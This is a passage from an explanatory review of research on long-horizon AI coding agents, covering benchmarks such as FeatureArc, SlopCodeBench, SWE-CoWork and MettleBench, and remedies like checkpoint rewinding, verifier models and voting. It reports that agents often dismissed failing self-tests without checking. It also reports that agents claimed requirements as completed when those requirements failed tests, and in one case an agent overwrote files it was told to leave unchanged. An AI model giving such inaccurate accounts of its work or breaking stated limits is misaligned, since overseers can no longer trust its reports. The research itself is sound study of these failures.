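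The 57% is a share of events, though, so long chains count more than short ones. A logic error that breaks a test for ten milestones counts ten times, while an omission that the agent repairs at the next milestone hardly counts. Logic errors may therefore make up less than 57% of the original mistakes but last longer. The analysis also covers only one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

Giving an agent more time did not reliably help, and an agent can't use extra time to repair a breakage it doesn't know about. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 26.5% when it worked for 18.75 hours per project in a harness that allowed up to 3,000 iterations per milestone, and 28.9% when it worked for 8.2 hours per project in OpenAI's own harness.

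### When the second stage needs the first

The models in SWE-Milestone date from early 2026 or before. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of its 73 tasks follows a single feature through two to ten stages taken from a real project's history. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second stage adds a command that starts a job the same way and waits for it to finish. If the first command returns the wrong identifier, the second waits for the wrong job, even if the agent writes the second command well.

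The agent keeps the same session and files throughout. Hidden tests run after each stage, but nobody tells the agent the results or restores working code. On average, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of runs ended with the whole feature working. Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3% on the same two measures. The success rate fell from 44.4% of runs on two-stage tasks to 1.5% on tasks with five or more stages. If stages succeeded independently at the first-stage rate, it would be 39% for two stages and about 10% for five. Agents did worse than this on the longest tasks, although the individual stages of those tasks may also have been harder.

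Agents passed a stage's tests of new behavior 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. As with the clustered errors discussed earlier, hard tasks could produce this gap without one failure causing another. The researchers therefore compared agents working on the same stage of the same task, and the gap remained (72.6% against 29.0%). However, the agents that had passed the previous stage were probably stronger, so this comparison doesn't control for ability. The gap also appears within each agent's own results, which controls for ability but no longer for the task.

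The failed runs give more direct evidence. Models that reviewed them attributed 47.1% of the failures in later stages wholly to earlier defects and another 25.9% partly to them. One of the researchers labeled 90 of these failures without seeing the models' judgments and agreed with all of them. The amount of text seems to have mattered much less. Success rates were only five or six percentage points lower when the harness had summarized older context, but 48 points lower when the previous stage had failed.

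Regressions, in which a later edit breaks something that worked, play a much smaller role in FeatureArc's results than in SWE-Milestone's. The agent broke older behavior in only 3.3% of the FeatureArc runs where the finished feature worked, and in 11.1% of all runs. SWE-Milestone also has longer projects, with 9 to 23 milestones each, and older models. More importantly, agents in both benchmarks rarely repaired damage once they had moved on. Of the 525 FeatureArc runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

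### What agents checked before they stopped

Agents could have found many of these defects by testing. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's own last test passed, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behavior, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, a passing self-test was even less informative, and only 24.5% of stages with one passed the hidden tests.

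One reason is that an agent's misunderstanding can affect both its program and its tests. If a specification gives a time limit in seconds and the agent reads it as milliseconds, it will write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. Even when an agent's tests covered every listed requirement, 45% of stages failed. To check whether the hidden tests were unfair, a researcher examined 60 cases in which the agent's code passed its own thorough test but failed the hidden tests. In 46 cases, the specifications stated or implied the expected behavior. In the other 14, it followed from the code that the agent started with.

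The agent's final self-test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of them, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or as older than its own changes, but it had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23. Some of the dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test went on to pass the hidden tests. But in a project that carries code forward, the agent may have introduced the defect in an earlier stage. Running the test on the starting code would show that the defect was there before the current stage began, but not whether the agent had caused it.

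Agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. This suggests that detection is a bigger obstacle than repair, although the errors agents noticed may also have been the easiest to fix. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents often reached a working repair because existing tests showed them what was wrong, whereas FeatureArc hid the tests that would have exposed the defect.

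### Code that gets harder to change

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of decline with 36 programming problems that have 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and decides how to organize the program. At each checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation. In one problem, it writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it.

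None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include all the ones from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5's result rises to 28.1% when counting only the current checkpoint's tests, and to 66.8% when counting only that checkpoint's core tests. So GPT-5.5 usually got the core functionality right but missed unusual inputs, error handling or earlier requirements.

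The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. The calculation gives each function f a mass,

mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f),

where L is the number of lines and C is the cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of decisions in the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines (mass 120) and ten small functions with a combined mass of 150. Its erosion is 120/270 = 44%. If the agent adds the next feature by extending the large function to a complexity of 18 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 216 and erosion rises to 59%.

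Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, because the agent kept adding branches to it instead of writing separate functions. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python repositories on GitHub:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
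| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Projects in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The comparison favors the human projects in some ways. Many of them are large and mature, while the agents wrote small new programs, where one complicated function can hold most of the complexity. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' code, but they compare checkpoints that each add a whole set of features with sampled changes to a repository, some of which may be tiny.

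It is also unclear whether the messier code caused later failures. A prompt that warned against bloated code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt did not improve test results for two other models either. Cleaner code therefore did not lead to more correct code over histories of three to eight checkpoints. Messy code might cause problems only in longer projects, or when a person has to read the program.

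### Most of the parts but not the whole

These benchmarks show a wide gap between partly and completely finished work. The gap is widest in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which puts agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent receives a brief handoff note and must collect the requirements from colleagues and documents, some of which conflict. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the note averages a little over 200 words and that the requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests of new behavior but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments, respectively.

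Much of this follows from the pⁿ formula, with required parts in place of steps. An agent that gets each of ten independent parts right 90% of the time completes only 35% of assignments. In practice, parts often succeed or fail together, because they rely on the same function or the same reading of the requirements. The agent then completes more assignments with the same average score:

| How the ten parts depend on each other | Average share of parts right | Assignments completed |
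| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 90% | 35% |
| Five pairs that succeed or fail together | 90% | 59% |
| Two groups of five | 90% | 81% |
| All ten together | 90% | 90% |

One way to compare real results with this is to calculate how many independent parts would produce the same gap between the share of parts passed, q, and the completion rate, s. That number is ln(s)/ln(q). Two other benchmarks provide suitable figures. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 single tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) gives second-hand figures for Stripe Evals, a payment company's test of agents on real payment integrations.

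| Benchmark | Average share of parts right | Everything right | Equivalent independent parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-CoWork, leading models | 63% | 8% | 5.5 |
| LongCLI-Bench, new requirements, Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 20.0% | 2.4 |
| Stripe Evals | 78.1% | 29.4% | 5.0 |

Assignments of this size almost certainly involve more than two to six checks, so success on one part must be strongly correlated with success on the others. LongCLI-Bench shows this directly. Opus 4.6 met every new requirement in 20% of its runs and completed less than 30% of the steps in another 38%, so over half its runs were near one extreme or the other.

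The same arithmetic applies to damage to existing code. In LongCLI-Bench, every model kept at least 98% of the old functions working on average, but 12% to 30% of runs broke at least one. DeepSeek-V3.1 broke nothing in 88.3% of its runs, the best record, but it also met the fewest new requirements, and an agent that changes little has few chances to break anything.

Agents' failure to learn all the requirements does not seem to explain the low completion rate in SWE-CoWork. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more tests but completed no more assignments. Without that help, Opus 5.5 addressed 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. If it had a 64% chance with each of six colleagues, it would get everything 7% of the time.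 This matches its completion rate, but the match seems to be a coincidence.

That result also shows the limits of the independent-parts model. If each assignment had 5.5 independent parts, increasing the share of passed tests from 63% to 79% would raise completion from 8% to about 27%. A rise that large would be hard to miss among 101 assignments. Most assignments therefore probably contain at least one requirement that the agent fails even when it knows about it. Agents did not reliably recognize these failures, since 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests.

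In LongCLI-Bench, help had a very different effect. When people gave Opus 4.6 a plan without code, its average step score rose by a similar amount, from 50.7% to 65.4%, but its rate of complete success rose from 16.7% to 58.3%. The runs that still failed must have completed at most 17% of the steps on average. The plan seems to have removed an obstacle that had blocked whole tasks.

Opus 4.6 reached almost the same success rate, 55.0%, without a plan when it could see its test results and try again. Either kind of help was enough for many tasks, so the failures don't divide neatly into bad planning and bad execution. Feng and colleagues chose their 20 tasks after removing the many assignments that an earlier agent had handled well, so the low success rate without help isn't typical of tasks that take a person two or three days.

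### Results from companies and maintainers

Agents do much better on single changes to sound code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test built from 65 changes that the data company's engineers had already merged. The agents received the code from before each change and a description of what to build. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5 in Snowflake's own harness, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries (pass@3), so its success rate on a single attempt was probably lower. Snowflake has an interest in the result because it built the harness, but the result is consistent with the high scores in SWE-Milestone's independent setting.

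Passing the automated tests doesn't mean that a project would accept a change. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 contributions by AI agents, and found that they would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers are strict with people too, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and used the result as a baseline. Without that baseline, a low acceptance rate could reflect either poor code from the agents or strict reviewing.

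The agents in that study used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better. The tested agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' objections, a chance human contributors normally get. The study therefore measures how often a first draft is acceptable, and an agent might fix many of the rejected changes after one round of comments.

One of the largest reported successes is the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described using AI agents to port its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read closely, so confidence in the result has to come mainly from tests.

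A port is also unusually well suited to agents because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun also came with tests that could reveal a difference soon after an agent introduced it. FeatureArc's agents had neither advantage, and they often built later stages on defects that no visible test exposed. Sumner also supervised the port and knew the program better than anyone, so he could recognize mistakes that the tests missed. His account shows that agents can complete a great deal of engineering under these conditions. But nobody repeated the port without the tests or without Sumner, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the agents.

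The account is also a self-report by someone with an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025. Outsiders can run the finished program, so falsely claiming success would be risky, but they can't easily check how much human work went into it. Selection bias is a harder problem. If twenty teams attempt such a port and only the three that succeed write about it, readers will see no failures. The benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers often discard tasks that agents already solve.

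Routine use falls between these extremes. In 43.5% of the 8,728 Tencent coding sessions that Wang and colleagues describe, the user sent at least one follow-up. The first follow-up most often added a constraint (30.1%), clarified a requirement (19.7%) or asked for more functionality (17.9%). Some of these messages corrected an agent that had misunderstood the request, while others continued the work.

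OpenAI stated in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The company measured this itself, but the figure is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more credible. It covers only successful tasks, so if 70% of all such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 35% would have succeeded without help. The statement alone doesn't show how extensive those interventions were, and they could have ranged from approving a command to replacing the agent's whole approach.

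## Trials of remedies

When an agent succeeds after a person steps in, researchers cannot easily tell which part of the help mattered. An automated remedy is easier to test because they can give it to some runs and withhold it from others, keeping the model and tasks the same. If success rises, the problem it targets was probably a real cause of failure. The main complication is that many remedies also give the agent more attempts or computing time, which can raise success without fixing any particular problem.

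### Returning to an earlier state

An agent that damages its files normally has to repair them with further actions, while its context still contains the failed attempt. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent go back instead. Their software saves a checkpoint at every call to the model, containing both the context and the files in the agent's workspace. A rewind has four steps:

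1. The agent decides that it is stuck and asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what it did next.
2. It picks one and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which explanation turned out to be false.
3. The software restores the files and the context to that checkpoint without rerunning any commands.
4. It adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

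To test this, the researchers built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has between 5 and 12 hidden checks in a fixed order. In one assignment, the agent has to recover colleagues' deleted work from a code repository and erase leaked passwords from its history. An agent that erases the passwords first can permanently destroy the deleted work. After each submission, the agent learns which check failed first and may try again. The run ends if the agent fails the same check five times in a row.

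The table shows the share of assignments that agents completed under four strategies, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor that can block actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, although its lead over starting again was not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 mini.

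In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and build a catalog, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. The agent that could only continue repaired the library, then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the original files but discarded the repaired library, and 26 attempts failed in various ways. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it, and finished the task with the repaired library intact.

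A paired test gives stronger evidence about the cause. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and made two copies of each final state. The agents working from both copies received the same record of the failure and a request to try something different, but only one could rewind. Agents rescued 30% of the runs with rewinding and 8% without it. The model and the damage were the same in each pair, so being unable to go back must have kept some of these runs from succeeding, though most failed again even with rewinding.

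Restoring only the files or only the context worked much less well than restoring both. When the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context, GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of assignments, little better than continuing. When it restored the context but left the files unrestored, the rate fell to 43.9%, well below continuing. The agent's context then described earlier versions of the files. An agent with an outdated picture of its workspace can apparently do worse than one that continues in a damaged workspace.

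The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks described earlier, where AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%. That is a difference of four tasks out of 89, which could be due to chance. MettleBench suits AgentRewind better because many of its assignments involve operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, though each one can also be solved without going back.

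Zhuang and colleagues also report larger gains on longer tasks. But they measured a task's length by how long the agent took when it could only continue, not rewind, and an agent that gets stuck takes longer. Some of the "long" tasks may therefore be ones on which the agent got stuck, where rewinding would help most.

AgentRewind also depends on feedback that reveals errors, because an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to rewind. MettleBench's checks provided this feedback after every submission, whereas agents in FeatureArc received none and usually overlooked their earlier errors. The experiment set no limit on time, steps or text, so it is also uncertain how much of each AgentRewind needs. It kept improving after the other strategies had leveled off, so getting the full benefit requires long runs.

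### Outside effects and bad plans

AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, so it can't undo an email, a payment or a request to another service. Suppose an agent deploys a program to a test server, gets stuck, and rewinds to a point before the deployment. The server still runs the new version, but the restored context has no record of the deployment. Unless the agent recorded it in its note, it may deploy the program again. A rewind can therefore cause the same kind of duplicate action that lost replies caused in Li's simulation.

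A checkpoint also can't repair a bad plan that the agent made before it. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again.

The same analysis found only one run in which a checkpoint would have both detected and undone the fault, because saving a state doesn't show whether it is correct. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the fault in 74% of runs, and stating the task's requirements clearly at the start could have done so in 67%. These percentages come from a language model's judgments of finished runs, and nobody reran the agents with the remedies. AgentRewind's notes tell the agent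 what has already failed, so they may also help it avoid some bad plans that it would repeat after a plain restore.

### A small model that looks for mistakes

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find the wrong steps in a run. Scout is far smaller than the frontier models that did poorly at this task. For training data, the researchers used the labeled software and terminal runs described earlier. They gave the labels to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote an explanation for each step, and they kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched every label. They then trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 runs. In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning favored the ones with the highest reward.

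The choice of reward matters because most steps are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout recognizes as correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. Take a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones:

| What the verifier does | R_c | R_i | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
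| Clears 18 correct steps and catches 1 wrong one | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

An average would give all three the same reward, so a verifier that had begun to find mistakes would gain nothing over one that ignored the run. The product rewards only a verifier that can do both jobs. It has a drawback early in training, when it stays at zero until the verifier catches at least one mistake. Rahman and colleagues therefore added a second term, so that the reward for a run with mistakes is

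r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if Scout correctly says that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. If a run has no mistakes, R_i is undefined, and Scout earns the first 0.7 only by calling every step correct.

The researchers then used Scout to choose among several finished runs of the same task. Scout estimated how likely each run was to be correct, and they kept the run with the highest estimate.

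| Benchmark | Runs per task | Success of a single run | Success of the run Scout chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

These gains require much more compute. The 3.1-point gain on BixBench took 16 runs per task instead of one, plus the compute for Scout to read them. BixBench is the cleanest test because Scout's training included no biological tasks. It did include terminal and software tasks, so Scout may have learned features of those benchmarks that don't carry over to other work.

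Choosing among runs also can't fix a failed one, so even a perfect verifier doesn't help when every attempt fails. In the Toolathlon runs that Lee analyzed, a perfect choice among three attempts would have raised success only from about 24% to 35%.

The result shows that agents could already solve some of the tasks they failed, since Scout changed neither the model nor its runs. It is weaker evidence that the improvement came from finding the first mistake. Scout's estimate covers the whole run, so Scout may pick successful runs for other reasons, such as a more thorough final test.

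Using a verifier to correct a run in progress would be harder, because false alarms accumulate. A verifier that wrongly flagged 2% of correct steps would interrupt 43% of 28-step runs that contained no mistakes (1 − 0.98²⁸). The monitor in MettleBench shows how much interruptions can reduce success. It was also a 4-billion-parameter model, and it checked every action for safety, rather than for mistakes, before the agent could carry it out. With the monitor, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. Some of the monitor's blocks were justified, but many probably stopped useful work.

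### Training agents on faulty tools and unclear requests

If agents fail because they have only practiced with reliable tools, practice with unreliable ones should help. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated service tasks in *Learning to Act under Noise*. During reinforcement learning, they made some users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and made some tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or needlessly long replies.

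They disturbed at most half of the attempts at each task and compared each attempt only with others under the same conditions, so that the agent didn't lose reward merely because its tools had failed. When the agent's success rate with disturbances came within five percentage points of its rate without them, they made the disturbances more frequent and more severe.

The table compares this with the same training method without disturbances. The figures are averages across the study's six service domains.

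| Model and training | Success on disturbed tasks | Success on undisturbed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, disturbed training | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, disturbed training | 32.1% | 37.7% |

The gain was larger on disturbed tasks, as expected if lack of practice was part of the problem. But more disturbance in training wasn't always better. On delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 21.5% of the time with the gradual schedule, 16.0% with ordinary training, and only 13.3% when the researchers disturbed every training attempt.

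This doesn't show that the skill carries over to unfamiliar faults, because the test, AgentNoiseBench, uses much the same kinds of disturbance as the training did, and several researchers worked on both.

Agent-Reflex goes further by teaching the agent how to recover. Dong and colleagues injected errors based on their log of real tool replies and had nine models attempt the same tasks. They compared successful runs with failed ones to extract recovery rules, such as what to check after a certain error. They rewound failed runs to just before the first mistake, gave the model the relevant rule, and kept the new attempt if it solved the task. They removed the rule from the resulting training example, so the model had to learn to recover without being told how. Other examples started the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user.

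Removing the examples that began in the middle of a failed run hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds. Without them, success on disturbed customer-service tasks fell from 45.9% to 41.3%. This supports the view that seeing clean solutions isn't enough and agents also need practice recovering from their own mistakes.

The full system averaged 29.1% on AgentNoiseBench, compared with 25.9% for the method of Chen and colleagues on the same base model. On the customer-service half, Agent-Reflex became much better at the tasks in general but no more resistant to disturbance. It scored 62.1% on undisturbed tasks and kept 74% of that score when tools or users became unreliable, while the untrained model kept 77% of its own score. On the other half, which covers delivery, shops and travel, the share kept rose from 39% to 70%.

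Zhou and colleagues ran the clearest test of unfamiliar faults. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but never with a tool call that failed while running. When they then made the first call fail, the model's performance fell by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 31.5 for the same model trained on clean tasks. Training on the other disturbances therefore reduced the loss by about 27%.

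The improvement came mainly from retrying more often. The model gave up in about 240 runs, down from 380, but made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. Retrying raises the benchmark score, but in real work it could duplicate a payment or a deployment.

None of these three studies tested the trained agents on engineering. They used small open models and tasks such as changing a booking or making a single tool call. Their results suggest that agents can learn to handle a failed request, but do not show whether the same training would help an agent notice that a library update has changed a default setting.

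### Splitting a task into steps and voting on each

One remedy for random slips is to ask the model several times and take a vote among its answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

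MAKER makes a separate request for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The system samples answers for the same move until one has three more votes than any other. It also discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

The benefit of voting follows from a short calculation. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and treat all wrong votes as votes for the same answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one side leads by k. If the correct answer wins after the wrong one has received a votes, the sequence of votes has probability

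p^(a+k) × q^a.

Swapping every vote in that sequence produces one in which the wrong answer wins, with probability q^(a+k) × p^a. The first is (p/q)^k times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the correct answer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^k),

and a task of s steps succeeds with probability P^s. This is the pⁿ formula again, but with a much higher accuracy per step. For 1,048,575 steps:

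| Lead required | Success if each vote is 99% accurate | Success if each vote is 99.9% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes an error about 99 times less likely. The required lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step needs about k/(p − q) votes on average, where k is the required lead and p and q are the probabilities that a vote is right or wrong, so a lead of four needs roughly four times as many requests as no voting.

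All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the model gets one confusing step right only 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Voting until one answer leads by four then reduces the chance of a correct result to 16%, and one such step is enough to ruin the whole run.

Shared errors seem common in real agent work. In Lee's Toolathlon data, at least two of three runs succeeded for roughly a quarter of model-task pairs, about the same as the success rate of a single run. A majority vote among whole runs would therefore have barely raised the success rate, even with a perfect way to recognize matching results.

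MAKER also depends on knowing beforehand how to divide the task. In the Towers of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move from the current position of the disks alone. Nobody can list in advance the steps for making a language model train faster, because the result of one experiment determines which experiment should come next. Votes on code are also difficult to count, since two correct programs can look completely different. An engineering agent could still use voting for small questions with definite answers, such as which of 40 log files contains the lowest loss.

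The experiment shows that a language model can complete a million dependent steps if it knows the method and something corrects its occasional errors. It can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of giving each step a fresh, short context, which also protected the model from self-conditioning on its earlier mistakes.

### Notes in files, and the harness around the model

Engineering agents can't start every step with a complete description of the problem, so they need another way to preserve what they have learned. One option is to keep the plan, results and failed attempts in files. When the context fills up or a new session begins, the agent reads the files instead of relying on a summary of the old conversation.

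The MettleBench strategy of starting again is a partial test of this. Each new attempt began with an empty context and the original workspace. It inherited only a file in which the harness listed the failed checks, the error messages, and any checks that had passed earlier and then broken. GPT-5.4 completed 78.0% of the assignments this way, compared with 62.2% when it continued with its full history in the same workspace, including any damage from earlier attempts.

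Restarting had the opposite effect on Terminal-Bench, where it lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 70.8%. Notes don't replace working files, which an agent has to rebuild after a restart. The experiment also didn't test restarts without notes, so some of the gain on MettleBench may come from the fresh attempts alone.

AgentRewind offers a more direct comparison, because Zhuang and colleagues removed only the notes and left the rest of the system unchanged. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% it reached without rewinding. The set-up may explain part of this drop. The researchers ran the model at its least random setting, so an agent that returned to an identical context without a note would tend to repeat its earlier choice.

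Notes can also preserve a mistake, as the overoptimistic experiment reports did in Trehan and Chopra's projects. The MettleBench file was safer from this because the harness compiled it from test results rather than the agent's own account. The next session could check a project file that records the command, the log and the measured loss, but not one containing only "the new optimizer works".

Keeping notes and restoring checkpoints are both changes to the harness. Zhuang and colleagues also provide one of the better comparisons between changing the harness and changing the model, since they used the same 82 assignments for both:

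| What changed | What stayed the same | Range of success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models | One harness, no rewinding | 28.0–73.2% |
| Three harnesses | GPT-5.4, no rewinding | 58.5–67.1% |
| Three harnesses | GPT-5.4 with rewinding | 81.7–87.8% |

Replacing one ordinary harness with another made much less difference than changing the model. Adding the ability to rewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points, depending on the harness, and put it above Qwen3.7-Max, the best model without rewinding. But GPT-5.4 mini with rewinding (51.2%) did worse than GPT-5.4 without it (62.2%), so a better harness did not make up for the weaker model.

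The ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. Including a much weaker model would widen the range across models, and including a badly designed harness would widen the range across harnesses. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, for example, changing the harness alone doubled one model's success rate. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the harness or the model matters more in general. On MettleBench, a harness that could undo damage helped a great deal because the assignments made damage easy to cause and hard to repair. The same feature would have been of little help to the agents in the six-day research projects, which could write and run their experiments but gave up on their ideas too soon.
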